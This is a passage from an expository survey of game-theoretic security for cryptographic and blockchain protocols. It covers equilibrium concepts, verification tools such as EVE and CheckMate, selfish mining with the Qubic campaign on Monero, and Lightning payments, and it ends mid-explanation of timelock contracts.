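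Checking that Bob's strategy does well after most messages isn't enough to rule out empty threats either. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob both gain 2 if both send the message 0, and both lose 2 if only one of them does. Otherwise they play the guessing game, which Alice almost always wins, for a payoff of 1. Suppose Bob plans never to send 0. Alice then avoids 0 as well, and after nearly all of her other messages Bob can do no better than guess. But his plan is an empty threat, because if Alice did send 0, he would also send 0 to gain 2 rather than lose 2.

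Gradwohl and colleagues propose threat-free Nash equilibrium, which requires less than subgame perfection. Alice faces an empty threat if she would gain by departing from the protocol when Bob responds in his own interest instead of carrying out his plan. A strategy profile is threat-free if no player faces an empty threat. The definition therefore allows Bob not to break Alice's code, since this does not deter her from anything. The computational version is restricted to strategies whose chance of breaking the cryptography is below some ε, which shrinks as the keys grow.

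In simple games where no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, every threat-free equilibrium has the same outcome as some subgame-perfect equilibrium. But Gradwohl and colleagues define threat-free equilibrium only for two players who take turns, except for a final simultaneous move, and leave larger groups for later work. The definition therefore does not cover Halpern and Teague's protocol, in which three people send messages at once.

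### Charging for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015), Halpern and Rafael Pass instead included the cost of computing in the payoffs. Bob then has a reason not to test a number, because even the little electricity it takes is worth more than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. This removes the need for a series of games or a definition of a negligible gain, and it also makes it possible to describe people who skip a difficult calculation out of laziness.

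The drawback is that a game may no longer have an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which choosing at random reduces a player's payoff more than always making the same choice. Whatever Bob does, some fixed choice wins Alice at least as much as any random one, with a smaller deduction, so she never chooses at random. Neither does Bob, for the same reason. But if both make fixed choices, at least one of them would do better to switch, so there is no equilibrium. The analyst also has to know how much computing reduces each participant's payoff, which may be as hard to find out as U⁺. Gradwohl and colleagues acknowledge that the approach handles limits on computing more generally than theirs, but note that it covers only Nash equilibrium and so does not rule out empty threats.

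### Pseudo-Nash equilibrium

Psomas and colleagues wanted a definition that game theorists can use without learning cryptography. They replace expected payoffs with something a player could observe. Imagine that Bob plays the game m times with the prescribed strategy and m times with a deviation, while the others follow the protocol, and compares his two average payoffs. The protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

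Pr[average with deviation ≥ average without] − Pr[average without ≥ average with deviation] ≤ ε.

A deviation counts only if it gains noticeably more often than it loses. In the formal definition, m grows as a fixed power of the security parameter k, and ε must eventually fall below every inverse power of k, such as 1/k².

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium can rank a strategy above one with a far higher expected payoff. Suppose a safe strategy pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected payoff is 1. A jackpot strategy pays 2²ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 2ᵏ. With k = 100, a player who tried the jackpot strategy a million times would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of ever winning. The safe strategy would almost certainly earn more, so it ranks higher under pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

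In ordinary games, whose payoffs are bounded and do not depend on k, pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibrium are the same. Psomas and colleagues also prove a replacement theorem:

1. Suppose a strategy profile is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium in a game with ideal, unbreakable cryptography, and the analyst replaces this with a real protocol that is secure against one cheating party. Suppose also that some deviation is observably profitable in the real game.
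2. Because the real protocol is secure, there is a matching deviation in the ideal game whose results no efficient program can tell apart from those of the real one.
3. The payoffs are then also impossible to tell apart, so the matching deviation is observably profitable too. This contradicts the assumption about the ideal game, so the profile is also a pseudo-Nash equilibrium in the real game.

A game theorist can therefore analyze an auction as if its sealed bids were perfectly secret, then replace that assumption with real cryptography without redoing the analysis. The theorem covers only players who deviate alone, so deviations by coalitions need a separate argument.

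Psomas and colleagues also state informally that every Nash equilibrium of the ideal game carries over in this way, but their own example shows that this requires bounded payoffs. If a single player chooses between the safe strategy and the jackpot strategy, the only Nash equilibrium is the jackpot strategy. That strategy is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, even though the game contains no cryptography.

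They apply the concept to a version of Halpern and Teague's protocol that gives up after k attempts. With α = 1/3, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/27, so the chance that all k fail is (26/27)ᵏ, which is negligible. The protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium even though everyone knows when it ends. It is not a computational Nash equilibrium in their example, because the payoffs grow exponentially with k and a player would gain a lot on average by continuing after the deadline.

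This is consistent with Halpern and Teague's theorem, which is about repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium only requires that no one person gains by deviating while the others follow the protocol, and participants who follow it almost never reach the last round. How rarely they reach it depends on k. With k = 128, a common choice in cryptography, all the attempts fail in about 0.8% of runs. A designer who wants a reliable protocol would have to choose the number of attempts separately from k.

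The five concepts differ on whether it is rational for Bob to guess without attacking the code, and on whether it is rational for the buyer to threaten to burn the deposit.

| Concept | Guess without attacking, fixed prize | Guess without attacking, prize grows like 2ᵏ | Buyer's empty threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | no | no | yes |
| Computational Nash | yes | not guaranteed | yes |
| Computational threat-free Nash | yes | not guaranteed | no |
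| Nash with costly computation | if attacking costs more than it gains | if attacking costs more than it gains | yes |
| Pseudo-Nash | yes | yes | yes |

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium is the most convenient equilibrium concept for combining game theory with cryptography. But it ignores any sufficiently rare event, even one unrelated to cryptography, so it doesn't suit participants who care about such events, such as people who insure against rare disasters.

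### Assumptions about other people's honesty

Psomas and colleagues' replacement theorem applies only to cryptographic assumptions about the world, for example that a mathematical problem is hard or that a piece of hardware is secure. It does not cover assumptions about behavior, such as that most participants are honest, because the game is supposed to predict whether participants will be honest.

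In their example, miners add blocks of transactions to a blockchain. They get a large reward for doing a task quickly and a small one for doing it slowly, and the blocks' timestamps show how long it took. Working quickly costs so much that miners do better by working slowly for the small reward. On a perfect ledger, they would therefore work slowly. But on some real blockchains, miners can manipulate the timestamps, so they can work slowly and still claim the large reward. A proof that the ledger is secure when most miners are honest does not rule this out, because miners have a reason to be dishonest.

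### Designing against one attacker

Juan Garay, Katz and colleagues addressed assumptions of this kind in *Rational Protocol Design* (2013) by modeling a game between a protocol's designer and a single outside attacker who can take over participants. The designer publishes a protocol, then the attacker studies it and chooses an attack. The attacker's payoff rises by a set amount for each kind of security breach, such as learning private data or falsifying a result, and falls for each participant taken over. The designer tries to minimize the highest payoff the attacker can achieve.

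Suppose a protocol keeps people's data private as long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the participants. The data are worth 10 to the attacker, and taking over each participant costs 4. With three participants, the attacker has to take over two, which costs 8 and leaves a profit of 2. With five, the attacker has to take over three, which costs 12, more than the data are worth. The designer can therefore derive the honest majority from the attacker's costs and gains instead of assuming it.

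Groce and colleagues also used the attacker's preferences, but in their model the attacker starts with a fixed number of corrupted participants. Garay and colleagues instead let the attacker decide how many participants are worth corrupting. They show that knowing the attacker's incentives can allow secure computation in settings where it is impossible against an arbitrary attacker. They also prove that a designer can first assume ideal communication channels and replace them later with real cryptography.

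To decide whether an attack counts as a breach, they compare the protocol with an ideal service that has explicit weaknesses, such as a command that reveals the private data. An attack that can be reproduced in the ideal service without using such a command earns the attacker nothing. A protocol meets their standard if attacking it is no more profitable than attacking an ideal service without weaknesses.

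The approach has two main limitations. The designer has to know what a breach is worth and what it costs to take over a participant. The approach also assumes that participants the attacker has not taken over will follow the protocol, even if they would gain by deviating. It therefore suits a bank that worries about hackers better than it suits Alice and Bob, who may both want to cheat.

In *But Why Does It Work?* (2018), Christian Badertscher, Garay and colleagues applied the method to Bitcoin. Earlier work had proved that Bitcoin's ledger is secure if honest miners control most of the computing power, but had not explained why miners should be honest. Badertscher and colleagues considered an attacker who earns money for each block added to the ledger and pays for the computing needed to mine it. They found that assuming miners maximize their revenue can reduce the honest-majority assumption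 to a fallback or, for some applications, replace it completely. An attacker who is paid only for blocks can usually earn as much by using computing power to mine new blocks as by using it to rewrite old ones.

This conclusion depends on the list of payoffs, which leaves out the profit from spending the same coins twice, the usual reason to rewrite the ledger. The list also counts how much miners earn rather than their share of all rewards, which is what selfish mining increases. In *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (2021), Badertscher, Yun Lu and Vassilis Zikas examined attackers who spend coins twice and found that the 2018 payoffs led to an unnatural conclusion about such attacks. With revised payoffs, attacking was the best strategy in settings where real attacks had taken place.

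## Checking a protocol by hand and by machine

To check whether a protocol is an equilibrium, an analyst looks for ways a participant could gain by deviating from it. This takes a few minutes on paper when the game has two players and a few moves. Larger games need software, and there are some questions about them that no software can answer.

### The search by hand

*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model of closing a Lightning payment channel. Alice wants her share of the money back. She can propose a joint closing, which Bob can sign or ignore. She can also close the channel alone, which is slower, or cheat by publishing an outdated division that favors her. If she cheats, Bob can ignore it, or pay a fee to prove it and take all her money in the channel.

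Suppose Alice and Bob each have 5 in the channel, cheating would move 2 from Bob to Alice, and the fee is 1. Closing the channel is worth 0.10 to each of them, and waiting costs Alice 0.02.

| Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes alone | has no move | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| proposes a joint closing | signs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| proposes a joint closing | ignores it | −5 | −5 |
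| cheats | ignores it | 2.08 | −1.90 |
| cheats | proves it | −5 | 4.10 |

The protocol tells Alice to propose a joint closing, and tells Bob to sign it and to prove any cheating. The check goes as follows:

1. Fix Bob's plan and try each of Alice's moves. She gets 0.10 by proposing, 0.08 by closing alone and −5 by cheating, so she has no reason to deviate.
2. Fix Alice's plan and try each of Bob's. He gets 0.10 by signing and −5 by ignoring her, so he has no reason to deviate either. The protocol is a Nash equilibrium.
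3. Repeat the search at every later position, including those that the protocol never reaches. If Alice has cheated, Bob gets 4.10 by proving it and −1.90 by ignoring it, so he would carry out his threat. The protocol is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Step 3 matters when fees are high. If the fee is 8, proving that Alice cheated leaves Bob with −2.90, so he would rather ignore the cheating. His threat is then empty, like the buyer's threat to burn the deposit, and Alice can get 2.08 by cheating.

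A player who moves several times may have to change several moves at once to gain. Suppose Alice gets 2 by following a protocol. If she skips a message, the protocol requires her to apologize, which leaves her with 1, but she could instead keep what she has received and get 3. Planning not to apologize makes no difference unless she also skips the message. She gains only by making both changes, so a check for Nash equilibrium has to try combinations of changes.

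A check for subgame-perfect equilibrium can try one change at a time. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, any profile that is not subgame-perfect has a position where a single change raises a player's payoff. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) uses this fact. In the example, the check finds the problem at the point after the skipped message, where a single change raises Alice's payoff from 1 to 3.

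### Why the search grows so fast

Correctness in the sense of Jamroga and colleagues is easy to check from the full payoff table. The analyst checks whether each profile is rational and, if so, whether it meets the objective. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the table.

But protocols are usually written as a list of possible steps, and the table can be vastly larger than the list. Forty yes-or-no decisions give about a trillion strategy profiles, and a model of closing a Lightning channel with only 221 positions has about 16 trillion.

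Jamroga and colleagues proved that checking whether a protocol is correct is coNP-complete when the input is the list of steps, provided that a computer can quickly test whether a single profile is rational and whether it meets the objective. If the protocol is incorrect, one rational profile that fails the objective proves it, and that profile is short and quick to check. If the protocol is correct, there may be no comparably short proof, because the analyst has to rule out every such profile.

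The result describes the worst case over all solution concepts. If the concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium and players see all earlier moves, the analyst can work backward through the game tree from the last decisions, visiting each position only once.

Checking whether a set of defenders is sufficient is coNP-complete even with a full table of outcomes, because the analyst has to consider every ranking of the outcomes that the defenders' support allows.

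### Goals in temporal logic

Some systems, such as servers, are supposed to run forever, so their games have no last decision to start from. Rational verification handles such systems by giving each participant a goal in temporal logic. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, write these goals with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Alice's goal might be that whenever Bob has her signature, she eventually gets his. Each participant prefers runs that satisfy their goal and has no other preferences.

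The method looks for a Nash equilibrium in four steps:

1. Turn each goal into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run and changes state as it goes. Each state has a number, and the run satisfies the goal if the smallest number that keeps recurring forever is even. Combine the automata with the system into one large graph.
2. Choose a set of winners, the players whose goals the run will satisfy. For each of the other players, the losers, find the positions from which everybody else, acting together, can keep that player from reaching their goal. This is a game between two sides, called a parity game, for which good algorithms exist.
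3. Delete every position from which some loser could still reach their goal by force, and every move by the others that would let a loser escape to such a position.
4. Search the rest of the graph for an endless path that satisfies all the winners' goals. If there is none, try another set of winners.

Any path found in step 4 gives an equilibrium. Everyone follows the path, and if a loser leaves it, the others switch to blocking that loser's goal. Winners have no reason to leave because they already get what they want.

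E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property. To solve it, the checker adds the requirement that the path in step 4 satisfy the property. For A-Nash, the problem of deciding whether every equilibrium satisfies the property, the checker searches for a counterexample by requiring the path to violate it.

In the naive signing protocol, Alice has the goal above and Bob's goal is to get her signature. If Bob keeps her signature without replying, he is a winner and she is a loser. But she could have reached her goal at the start by not signing, so step 3 deletes the starting position, and this run is not an equilibrium. Runs where both stop or both sign are equilibria. The protocol is therefore fair in every equilibrium and effective in some.

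With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the naive protocol was not effective in any Nash equilibrium. The result is different with yes-or-no goals because Bob no longer prefers cheating Alice to exchanging signatures with her. An analyst who uses such goals has to make sure that the goals still capture the temptation to cheat.

The method also accepts equilibria that depend on empty threats, because step 2 lets the others block a loser even if this prevents them from achieving their own goals. Gutierrez and colleagues regard Nash equilibrium as a starting point and expect similar methods to work for stricter equilibrium concepts.

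### EVE

Gutierrez and colleagues built this method into a free tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). The user describes each participant as a small program that lists the moves available in each situation, then specifies the participants' goals and the property to check. EVE reports whether an equilibrium exists and whether the property holds in some or all equilibria.

In one test, several computers kept copies of the same data. Each could either serve customers or exchange updates with the others, and its goal was to exchange updates again and again forever. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium, at least one computer also keeps returning to serving customers. The table gives the time in seconds that EVE and two other tools needed to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours:

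| Computers | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 761 |
| 6 | 17 | 255 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 4,697 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

Long goals and properties slow EVE down the most. In another test, two robots had to swap corners on a grid with obstacles. EVE's search for an equilibrium in which they never collide took 121 seconds on average on an 8 × 8 grid and 6,003 seconds on a 9 × 9 grid. Each of a robot's coordinates takes three binary digits on the smaller grid and four on the larger one, which makes the property longer. In the worst case, the automaton for a formula of length n has on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is about 65,000 for n = 4 and 4 billion for n = 5.

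The tools also gave different results for some games. Gutierrez and colleagues tested two versions of a three-player game that behave the same way but have different graphs. EVE found an equilibrium in both, while PRALINE and MCMAS found none in one of them. Players in EVE can react to each other's moves, whereas players in the other two tools react only to the resulting states, which may not reveal who deviated. The analyst therefore has to know what real participants can observe.

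### When chance plays a part

EVE's systems contain no randomness, so they can't represent a network that loses one message in a hundred. PRISM-games, a tool by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Gabriel Santos, can represent such a network because it handles games in which players move at the same time and chance decides part of what happens next. An analyst can ask about probabilities and expected rewards, for example whether Alice and Bob can together complete an exchange with a probability of at least 99%. This addresses Alcaide Raya's complaint that a model should distinguish a good network from a very bad one. But as Brugger and colleagues point out, PRISM-games needs a specific number for every payoff.

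When a game involves chance, checking its equilibria can also be undecidable. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) studies players who each maximize the probability of achieving a goal written in temporal logic. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether some Nash equilibrium without randomized strategies satisfies a given property with probability 1. This holds even for games with only three players who take turns.

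The proof turns any simple computer program into a game that has such an equilibrium exactly when the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs forever for all programs. The construction relies on players with unlimited memory. If each player's memory is limited to a size fixed in advance, the question becomes decidable, though still hard. If memory is unlimited, the question remains undecidable even when players can't see each other's moves.

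Checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium is easier than searching for an equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues show that an algorithm can always do this check in these games, although it may take doubly exponential time.

### When Nash is harder to check than subgame perfection

Rajasekaran and Vardi found that subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to check than Nash equilibrium in certain games, even though every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. These games involve chance, last a fixed number of rounds, and have players who want to reach certain states. The input is a description of the game and a small program for each player's strategy. The number of rounds is written in binary, so it can be huge even when the input is short, since one million takes only twenty digits.

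To show that a profile is not subgame-perfect, a checker only has to find one position where a small change to one player's strategy improves that player's chances of success. It tests a change by comparing the chances with and without it. This takes relatively little memory because the checker can recompute the numbers it needs instead of storing them.

For Nash equilibrium, the checker has to look for a better plan starting from the beginning of the protocol, as in the example with the skipped message. The value of an early move depends on the best moves after it, so the checker has to work through the rounds in order. Rajasekaran and Vardi proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some inputs require exponential time. Checking for Nash equilibrium can therefore take about as long as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

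The difference doesn't matter for small games such as closing the channel. It matters when a short description stands for a very long game.

Strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm outsiders without loss to its own members, are difficult to check because any coalition might have a harmful deviation. Ten participants can form 1,023 coalitions. Brice showed that deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is PSPACE-complete when the goals are numbers attached to the positions of a single graph, as in step 2 of EVE's method. When each goal is a separate automaton, the combined graph can be exponentially larger than the input, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

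In the table, P means that time grows as a fixed power of the input size. PSPACE means the same for memory, though the time may grow exponentially. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME stand for exponential and doubly exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do all rational profiles meet the objective, given the payoff table? | P-complete |
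| The same, given the protocol's steps | coNP-complete |
| Does some Nash equilibrium satisfy a property, with goals in temporal logic? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with chance and unlimited memory | undecidable |
| Is a given profile subgame-perfect, with chance and a fixed number of rounds? | in PSPACE |
| Is it a Nash equilibrium in the same kind of game? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs, on a single graph? | PSPACE-complete |
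| The same, with a separate automaton for each goal | EXPTIME-complete |

### CheckMate

CheckMate, a tool by Brugger and colleagues, accepts payoffs written with symbols, such as a − f for Alice's money minus the fee, so that it can check a financial protocol for every possible account balance instead of for chosen numbers. The input is a file that lists the players, the game tree with its payoffs, any conditions on the symbols, and the honest run to check. The user can also declare some amounts, such as the loss from waiting, to be smaller than any sum of money.

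CheckMate tests four properties:

- Weak immunity: a player who follows the strategy never ends up with a payoff below zero, whatever the others do.
- Weaker immunity: the same, except that the player may lose one of the very small amounts.
- Collusion resilience: no group of players, short of all of them, can raise its total payoff by deviating together while the others keep to the strategy.
- Practicality: the strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

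An honest run counts as secure if it has the properties of immunity, collusion resilience and practicality.

The closing example shows how immunity and practicality differ. Suppose the fee for proving that Alice cheated is 6. Bob would still prove it, because losing 0.90 is better than losing 1.90, so his threat is credible and a rational Alice won't cheat. But if she cheats anyway, Bob loses money despite following the protocol, so immunity fails.

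### From a game tree to arithmetic

CheckMate translates the question into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Each move at each position becomes a variable that is true if the strategy chooses that move. Some formulas require exactly one move per position, others fix the moves on the honest run, and the rest express the property to check.

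For weak immunity, there is one formula for each player and each ending of the game. If the player's own moves are compatible with that ending, their payoff there must be at least zero. In the closing example, Alice loses her whole balance a if Bob ignores her proposal, which gives the formula

Alice proposes a joint closing → −a ≥ 0.

The honest run makes the left side true, and a is positive, so Z3 finds no solution. CheckMate reports the attack, in which Bob ignores the proposal. There is only one such formula for each combination of players and endings, so CheckMate never has to list the trillions of profiles.

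Sometimes the right move depends on the values of the symbols. If Bob can choose between b and −b, he should choose b when b is positive and −b when b is negative. No single strategy works for all values, so CheckMate divides the problem into cases and looks for a strategy in each.

If a property holds, CheckMate can output a strategy that proves it. If the property fails, CheckMate can list the attacks and compute the weakest condition on the symbols that would make it hold. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice can end the game or let Bob choose between two endings. In the honest run, she lets him choose and he picks the ending that gives her a − 2 and himself b. The other ending gives her b. CheckMate finds that Bob can harm her if a is less than 2, and that weak immunity holds exactly when a is at least 2 and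 b is at least 0.

CheckMate can compute better conditions than people write by hand. An earlier manual analysis required both balances in the channel to be at least as large as the fee. When Brugger and colleagues deleted this condition, CheckMate computed an equivalent one. It also replaced the condition for practicality with a less restrictive one that was still sufficient.

### Speed, and the verdicts on Lightning

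Rain and colleagues rewrote CheckMate in a faster programming language and improved how it divides problems into cases. They compared the two versions on the same computer, with a limit of one hour:

| Game | Players | Positions | 2023 version, seconds | 2024 version, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a channel | 2 | 221 | 9.60 | 0.34 |
| Routing a payment | 3 | 21,688 | 242.54 | 6.83 |
| Unlocking a routed payment | 5 | 36,113 | 478.58 | 10.85 |
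| Tic-tac-toe without mirror images | 2 | 58,748 | 254.87 | 107.84 |
| Full tic-tac-toe | 2 | 549,946 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

In the full closing model, CheckMate proved that the joint closing is secure for all balances that meet the stated conditions. Unilateral closing fails practicality, but only because Alice does slightly better with a joint closing, so a failed property doesn't always mean that someone can steal money.

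The three-player model of routing a payment through other users does worse, failing weak immunity, collusion resilience and practicality. It still satisfies weaker immunity, so honest users can't lose actual money, though they may have to wait for it.

The five-player model covers only the last phase of a payment, when users unlock the money they have set aside for each other. It is practical and satisfies weaker immunity, but it is not collusion-resilient because of the wormhole attack, in which two users on the route take a third user's fee. In a simplified version of the model, the two attackers earn two fees by being honest and three fees minus a small waiting cost by cheating, so cheating earns more whenever the fee exceeds the waiting cost. The weakest condition CheckMate found for the five-player model is "false", so no restriction on the payoffs would help. Rain and colleagues conclude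 that the protocol itself has to change.

The victim of the wormhole attack ends up with a payoff slightly below zero, because she locked her money and earned nothing for it. Weaker immunity ignores such a small loss and compares her payoff with zero instead of with the fee she should have earned. The attack is found only by checking collusion resilience.

### What a positive verdict leaves out

CheckMate proves statements about a game tree, but a person has to decide what goes into the tree, which Brugger and colleagues say takes considerable expertise. A missing move can make a bad protocol look safe, as the attacks on Syverson's protocol showed, or a good protocol look bad. In the small closing model, the joint closing fails both forms of immunity because Alice's money is stuck if Bob ignores her. On the real network, she could still close the channel alone. The joint closing passes in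 the full model, which gives the players more options.

The trees also have to be finite, though an option to ignore a message can stand for a delay of any length. They can't include chance events or simultaneous moves. Brugger and colleagues hoped to include chance by analyzing parts of a game separately and combining the results, which might also help with large trees. Tools will need some such method to handle complete models of routing, because the trees grow quickly with each extra user.

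Payoffs raise similar problems. Collusion resilience covers bribes between players in the game tree, but covers a bribe from an outsider only if the analyst adds the outsider as a player. The analyst can reasonably treat the cost of waiting as smaller than any sum of money when the delay is an hour, but not when a business can't use most of its funds for two weeks.

CheckMate's definition of security also allows a different strategy for each property. Brugger and colleagues justify this by saying that the right defense may depend on the attack. But Bob sees only that Alice has deviated, and may not know whether she wants to harm him, is working with somebody else or has made a mistake. The strategies for the three properties might tell him to do different things. A designer who has to write one program for Bob can use CheckMate's option for testing a specific strategy to check that a single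 strategy satisfies all three properties.

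## How deployed protocols are exploited, and what deposits can do

Attackers can exploit moves and payoffs that a deployed protocol's designers left out of their model. Researchers have found profitable deviations in Bitcoin mining, in Lightning payments, and in a type of deadline-based contract used by Lightning and many other systems. Designers often respond by making participants put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. This works only if cheating leaves evidence and the deposit is large enough, and it is easy to underestimate how large it must be.

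### Why withholding blocks pays

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds a block of transactions to the chain and collects a reward. A miner's chance of being first is proportional to their share of the computing power. The rules require miners to publish every block immediately and to build on the longest chain they know. If two chains are equally long, miners build on the one they heard of first. Blocks on an abandoned branch earn nothing.

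Many people believed that a pool, a group of miners who share their rewards, could not beat these rules with less than half of the computing power. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that it can. In their strategy, selfish mining, the pool hides its new blocks so that everyone else wastes work on a branch that will lose:

1. The pool finds a block and keeps it secret. It starts on the next block while the other miners are still looking for a rival to the hidden one.
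2. If the others find a block now, the pool immediately publishes its own. The two branches are equally long. The pool builds on its own block, and so does a share γ of the other miners, because the pool's block reached them first. The next block decides which branch survives.
3. If the pool instead finds a second block, it has a lead of two and can no longer lose. It keeps mining in secret and publishes one old block for each block that the others find.
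4. When the others cut the lead to one, the pool publishes everything. Its branch is longer, so all miners switch to it, and the blocks that the others have added since the split earn nothing.

The pool risks losing a block only in step 2. Suppose it has 40% of the computing power and γ is 0. After it hides a block, the others find the next one with probability 0.6, and they then win the race with probability 0.6, so the pool loses its hidden block 36% of the time. The others lose far more. Out of every 100 blocks that miners find, the average result is:

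| | Pool | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks found | 40 | 60 |
| Blocks that end up in the chain | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Share of all rewards | 48.4% | 51.6% |

At first, this costs the pool money, because it collects about 34 rewards instead of 40. But about every two weeks, Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. The wasted blocks slow the chain down, so the next adjustment makes the puzzle easier. Rewards then return to their normal rate, and the pool collects 48% of them instead of 40%. A selfish pool therefore has to be able to wait for the adjustment before its income rises.

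In general, a pool with a share α of the computing power earns the following share of the rewards:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

This is more than α, the pool's fair share, if

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2.

The table gives R for three pool sizes, with the size above which selfish mining pays in the last row.

| Pool's computing power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
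| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Threshold | 33.3% | 25% | 0% |

A pool can raise γ by filling the network with nodes that do no mining but pass on the pool's blocks quickly and ignore rival blocks. Eyal and Sirer argued that this could bring γ close to 1, so that even a tiny pool would profit. They also found that, above the threshold, each member's income rises with the size of the pool. Other miners then want to join, and the members want to let them in, until the pool has a majority and controls the currency.

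The usual analysis of Bitcoin assumes an honest majority of miners. Miners seemed to have no reason to cheat, because each appeared to earn in proportion to their computing power whether or not they followed the rules. But selfish mining lets a miner whose share of computing power is above a threshold earn more than that share, so everyone following the rules is not a Nash equilibrium when such a miner exists.

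To repair this, Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches. This sets γ to 1/2 and the threshold to 25%, however well connected the pool is. Some pools were already larger than that at the time. Eyal and Sirer's prediction of a takeover also depends on how many miners would refuse to join the pool to protect the currency they are paid in, and they guessed that few would.

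### The Qubic campaign on Monero

Researchers have rarely been able to study selfish mining at scale in practice. They got a chance in August 2025, when the blockchain project Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who sends and receives money. Monero's blocks also don't reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks with the help of records that Monero users had collected by watching Qubic's network. They checked these against keys that Qubic disclosed after the end of each week. They attributed 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they examined to Qubic.

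Qubic's share averaged 23.4% and exceeded 50% only for a few hours at a time. Lee and Kim found ten periods, totaling 430 hours, in which miners had to abandon unusually many blocks, a sign of selfish mining. Qubic's share averaged 28.3% during those periods.

During these periods, γ was close to 0 because Qubic's blocks usually reached other miners after the rival blocks, even when Qubic had found its own earlier. With γ = 0, selfish mining is profitable only for a miner with more than 33.3% of the computing power. Qubic had 28.3%, so the theory predicts a loss, with Qubic getting only 24.6% of the blocks in the chain. It got 25.8%, which was still less than its share of the computing power.

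The results varied a lot between the ten periods. In two of them, Qubic's share of the chain exceeded its share of the computing power because it won more races than expected. In one of these it won 60% of the races with 34% of the computing power. In another period it won none of 14 races, and six times it mined two blocks on top of the same parent, so its own blocks competed with each other. Lee and Kim suspect that it was failing to coordinate its miners.

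Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so a selfish pool there benefits from easier puzzles much sooner than in Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimate that this earned Qubic 462 extra blocks in the gaps between its selfish periods. Over the periods and gaps together, Qubic still got only 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 that honest mining would have given it. When Lee and Kim repeated the analysis with 80 different definitions of a selfish period, Qubic earned less than its fair share during the periods every time.

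The random choice between equal branches would have helped Qubic by raising γ from about 0 to 1/2. By the formula, a pool with 28.3% of the computing power would then earn about 30% of the rewards. The repair protects a network against well-connected pools, but it helps badly connected ones.

Qubic may have had other reasons to continue. According to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy*, it sold the Monero it mined and used the money to buy and destroy its own tokens, to raise the value of the rest. This attracted miners, and Qubic's share of Monero's computing power rose from under 2% to over 27% within a few months. Its founder called the planned takeover an "economic demo". Monero pays 0.6 coins per block, so the missing 460 blocks were worth between $65,000 and $95,000 at the prices of the time, a small sum for a campaign that made headlines.

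It's hard to say whether the publicity was worth it. Between August 1 and October 17, the price of Qubic's token fell by 43%, while Monero's fell by 1%, but Lee and Kim point out that prices alone cannot settle the question. They also mention the "Goldfinger attack", in which an attacker profits from damage to the currency itself, though the prices show no lasting damage to Monero. A model whose only payoff is the block reward would have predicted that a pool of Qubic's size would mine honestly, but Qubic did not.

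Monero's users tried to defend the network by reconstructing Qubic's hidden blocks from its internal messages and publishing them early. Qubic encrypted the messages, and later omitted some transactions from them so that outsiders could not complete the blocks. Lee and Kim could not establish whether early publication reduced Qubic's rewards. Eyal and Sirer had doubted that infiltrating a selfish pool would work, because its managers could identify and expel anyone who leaked blocks.

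### Skipping a relay on a Lightning payment

Lightning users who don't share a channel can pay each other through relays. Suppose Alice wants to pay Edward 10 through Bob, Carol and Dave, who each charge a fee of 1. The rules are as follows:

1. Edward picks a secret number and sends Alice its hash.
2. Alice locks 13 in a contract with Bob. He gets the money if he shows her the secret within four days, and otherwise she gets it back. This is a hashed timelock contract. In the same way, Bob locks 12 for Carol with a deadline of three days, Carol locks 11 for Dave with two days, and Dave locks 10 for Edward with one day.
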